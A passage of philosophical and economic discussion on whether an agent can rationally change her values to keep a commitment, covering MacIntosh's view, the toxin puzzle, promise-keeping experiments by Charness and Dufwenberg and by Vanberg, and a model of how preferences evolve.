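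MacIntosh also argues that the change would be automatic because it is rationally required, which his critics deny. Experience can't easily settle the matter, because if someone sees the advantage of new values but keeps her old ones, MacIntosh can say that she isn't fully rational. He does accept that whether real people can change this way is an empirical question.

MacIntosh's everyday example is a teenager who longs for acceptance and learns that he will get it only if he stops caring what others think. Some teenagers do change like this, but usually slowly and with much discomfort. MacIntosh suggests that the discomfort may come from the situation rather than from any difficulty in changing. It could just as well be a sign that people can't change their values merely by seeing that they should.

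The toxin puzzle is a harder test, because the toxin will make you ill whatever you value. MacIntosh replies that people can want experiences they find unpleasant, as masochists, martyrs and believers who whip themselves do. He also argues that you can want this one illness, as part of a package with the intention to drink and the million dollars, and consistently avoid every other illness. So the new values would make sense, but you would still have to acquire them by midnight, and the attitudes in his examples presumably took much longer to form.

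If an agent can't change her values directly, she may be able to change them through conditioning, hypnosis, or spending time with people who will influence her. MacIntosh says she should include the method's drawbacks in her calculations. As with a lock, the burden worth accepting depends on what is at stake, so the defender should put up with a great deal, while the second mover might reasonably decide that a hypnotist costs too much. An agent who knows she can't come to want to drink the toxin in time shouldn't agree to buy a house with the million dollars.

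### Promises kept after they have worked

Many people already seem to have the values that the second mover needs, whether or not people can acquire new values on demand. Economists have tested this with games in which a player gains by breaking a promise and faces no penalty.

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) paired anonymous strangers. The first player could end the game with \$5 for each of them, or trust the second player. If he trusted her, she could either take \$14 and leave him with nothing, or take \$10 and roll a die that gave him \$12 five times out of six. The roll could also leave him with nothing, so if he got nothing, he couldn't be sure she had cheated him. She chose without knowing whether he had trusted her, but her choice counted only if he had, so she was in effect deciding what to do in the endgame.

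When the players couldn't communicate, 20 of 45 second players (44 percent) chose to roll. When the second player could first send a written message, 28 of 42 (67 percent) did. Many of the messages were promises, although nothing enforced them. First players also trusted their partners more often with messages (74 percent) than without them (56 percent).

Charness and Dufwenberg attributed this to guilt. A promise raises the other player's hopes, and people dislike disappointing hopes they know about. But people might instead care about keeping their word. Vanberg (2008) tested the two explanations against each other in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, using a similar choice. After pairs of players had exchanged messages, Vanberg switched some of the partners. The player who had to decide knew about the switch and could see what someone else had told the new partner. The new partner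 didn't know, and so had the same hopes as before.

Players chose to roll 73 percent of the time when they had made a promise to their current partner, but only 54 percent of the time when someone else had made it. The partners' hopes were much the same in both cases, so many people seem to care about keeping their own promises and not just about what others expect. However, the partners in Vanberg's experiment had no decision to make, so they didn't act on the promises. Only the experiment by Charness and Dufwenberg has the full structure of the second mover's problem.

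These results make the original puzzle look less typical of real life. The second mover in the puzzle cares only about her payoff, whereas many of these players gave up \$4 for a stranger they would never identify. The results also fit MacIntosh's view that people can want to keep a commitment for its own sake after it has influenced others. But they don't show that anyone acquired this value because it was useful, since the players presumably had it before the experiment.

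The experiments also can't show whether MacIntosh is right about how such people reason. A resolute agent who cared only about money would also keep her promise if she had planned to, so an observer couldn't distinguish her from them by her choice. The results don't establish what is rational either. The players who took the \$14 may have cared only about money and acted rationally given that value. The fact that most people keep a promise doesn't show that someone with different values has reason to.

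Values like these could also spread without anyone choosing them. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) models a population whose members act on their values, while their material payoffs determine which values become more common. If everyone can see everyone else's values, only an efficient outcome can be stable. In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, that rules out mutual defection. If everyone else defected, a few newcomers who cooperated only with one another would get 3 among themselves and 2 from the others, so their values would spread.

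If nobody can see anyone else's values, a stable outcome must be an equilibrium in the material payoffs, and the only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Newcomers who wanted to cooperate couldn't recognize one another, and would get a payoff of 1 whenever they cooperated with a defector. The contrast between these results doesn't require values to be perfectly visible or perfectly hidden. When people can almost always see one another's values, an outcome in which players don't randomize must still be efficient to be stable.

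Gauthier's and MacIntosh's commitments depend on visibility in the same way. But nobody in the model adopts a value because it is useful. People have different values, and some kinds become more common. The players in the promise experiments may have got their values this way. They could have grown up among people who knew them well enough to tell whether they kept their word, and then continued to keep it with strangers who couldn't tell.
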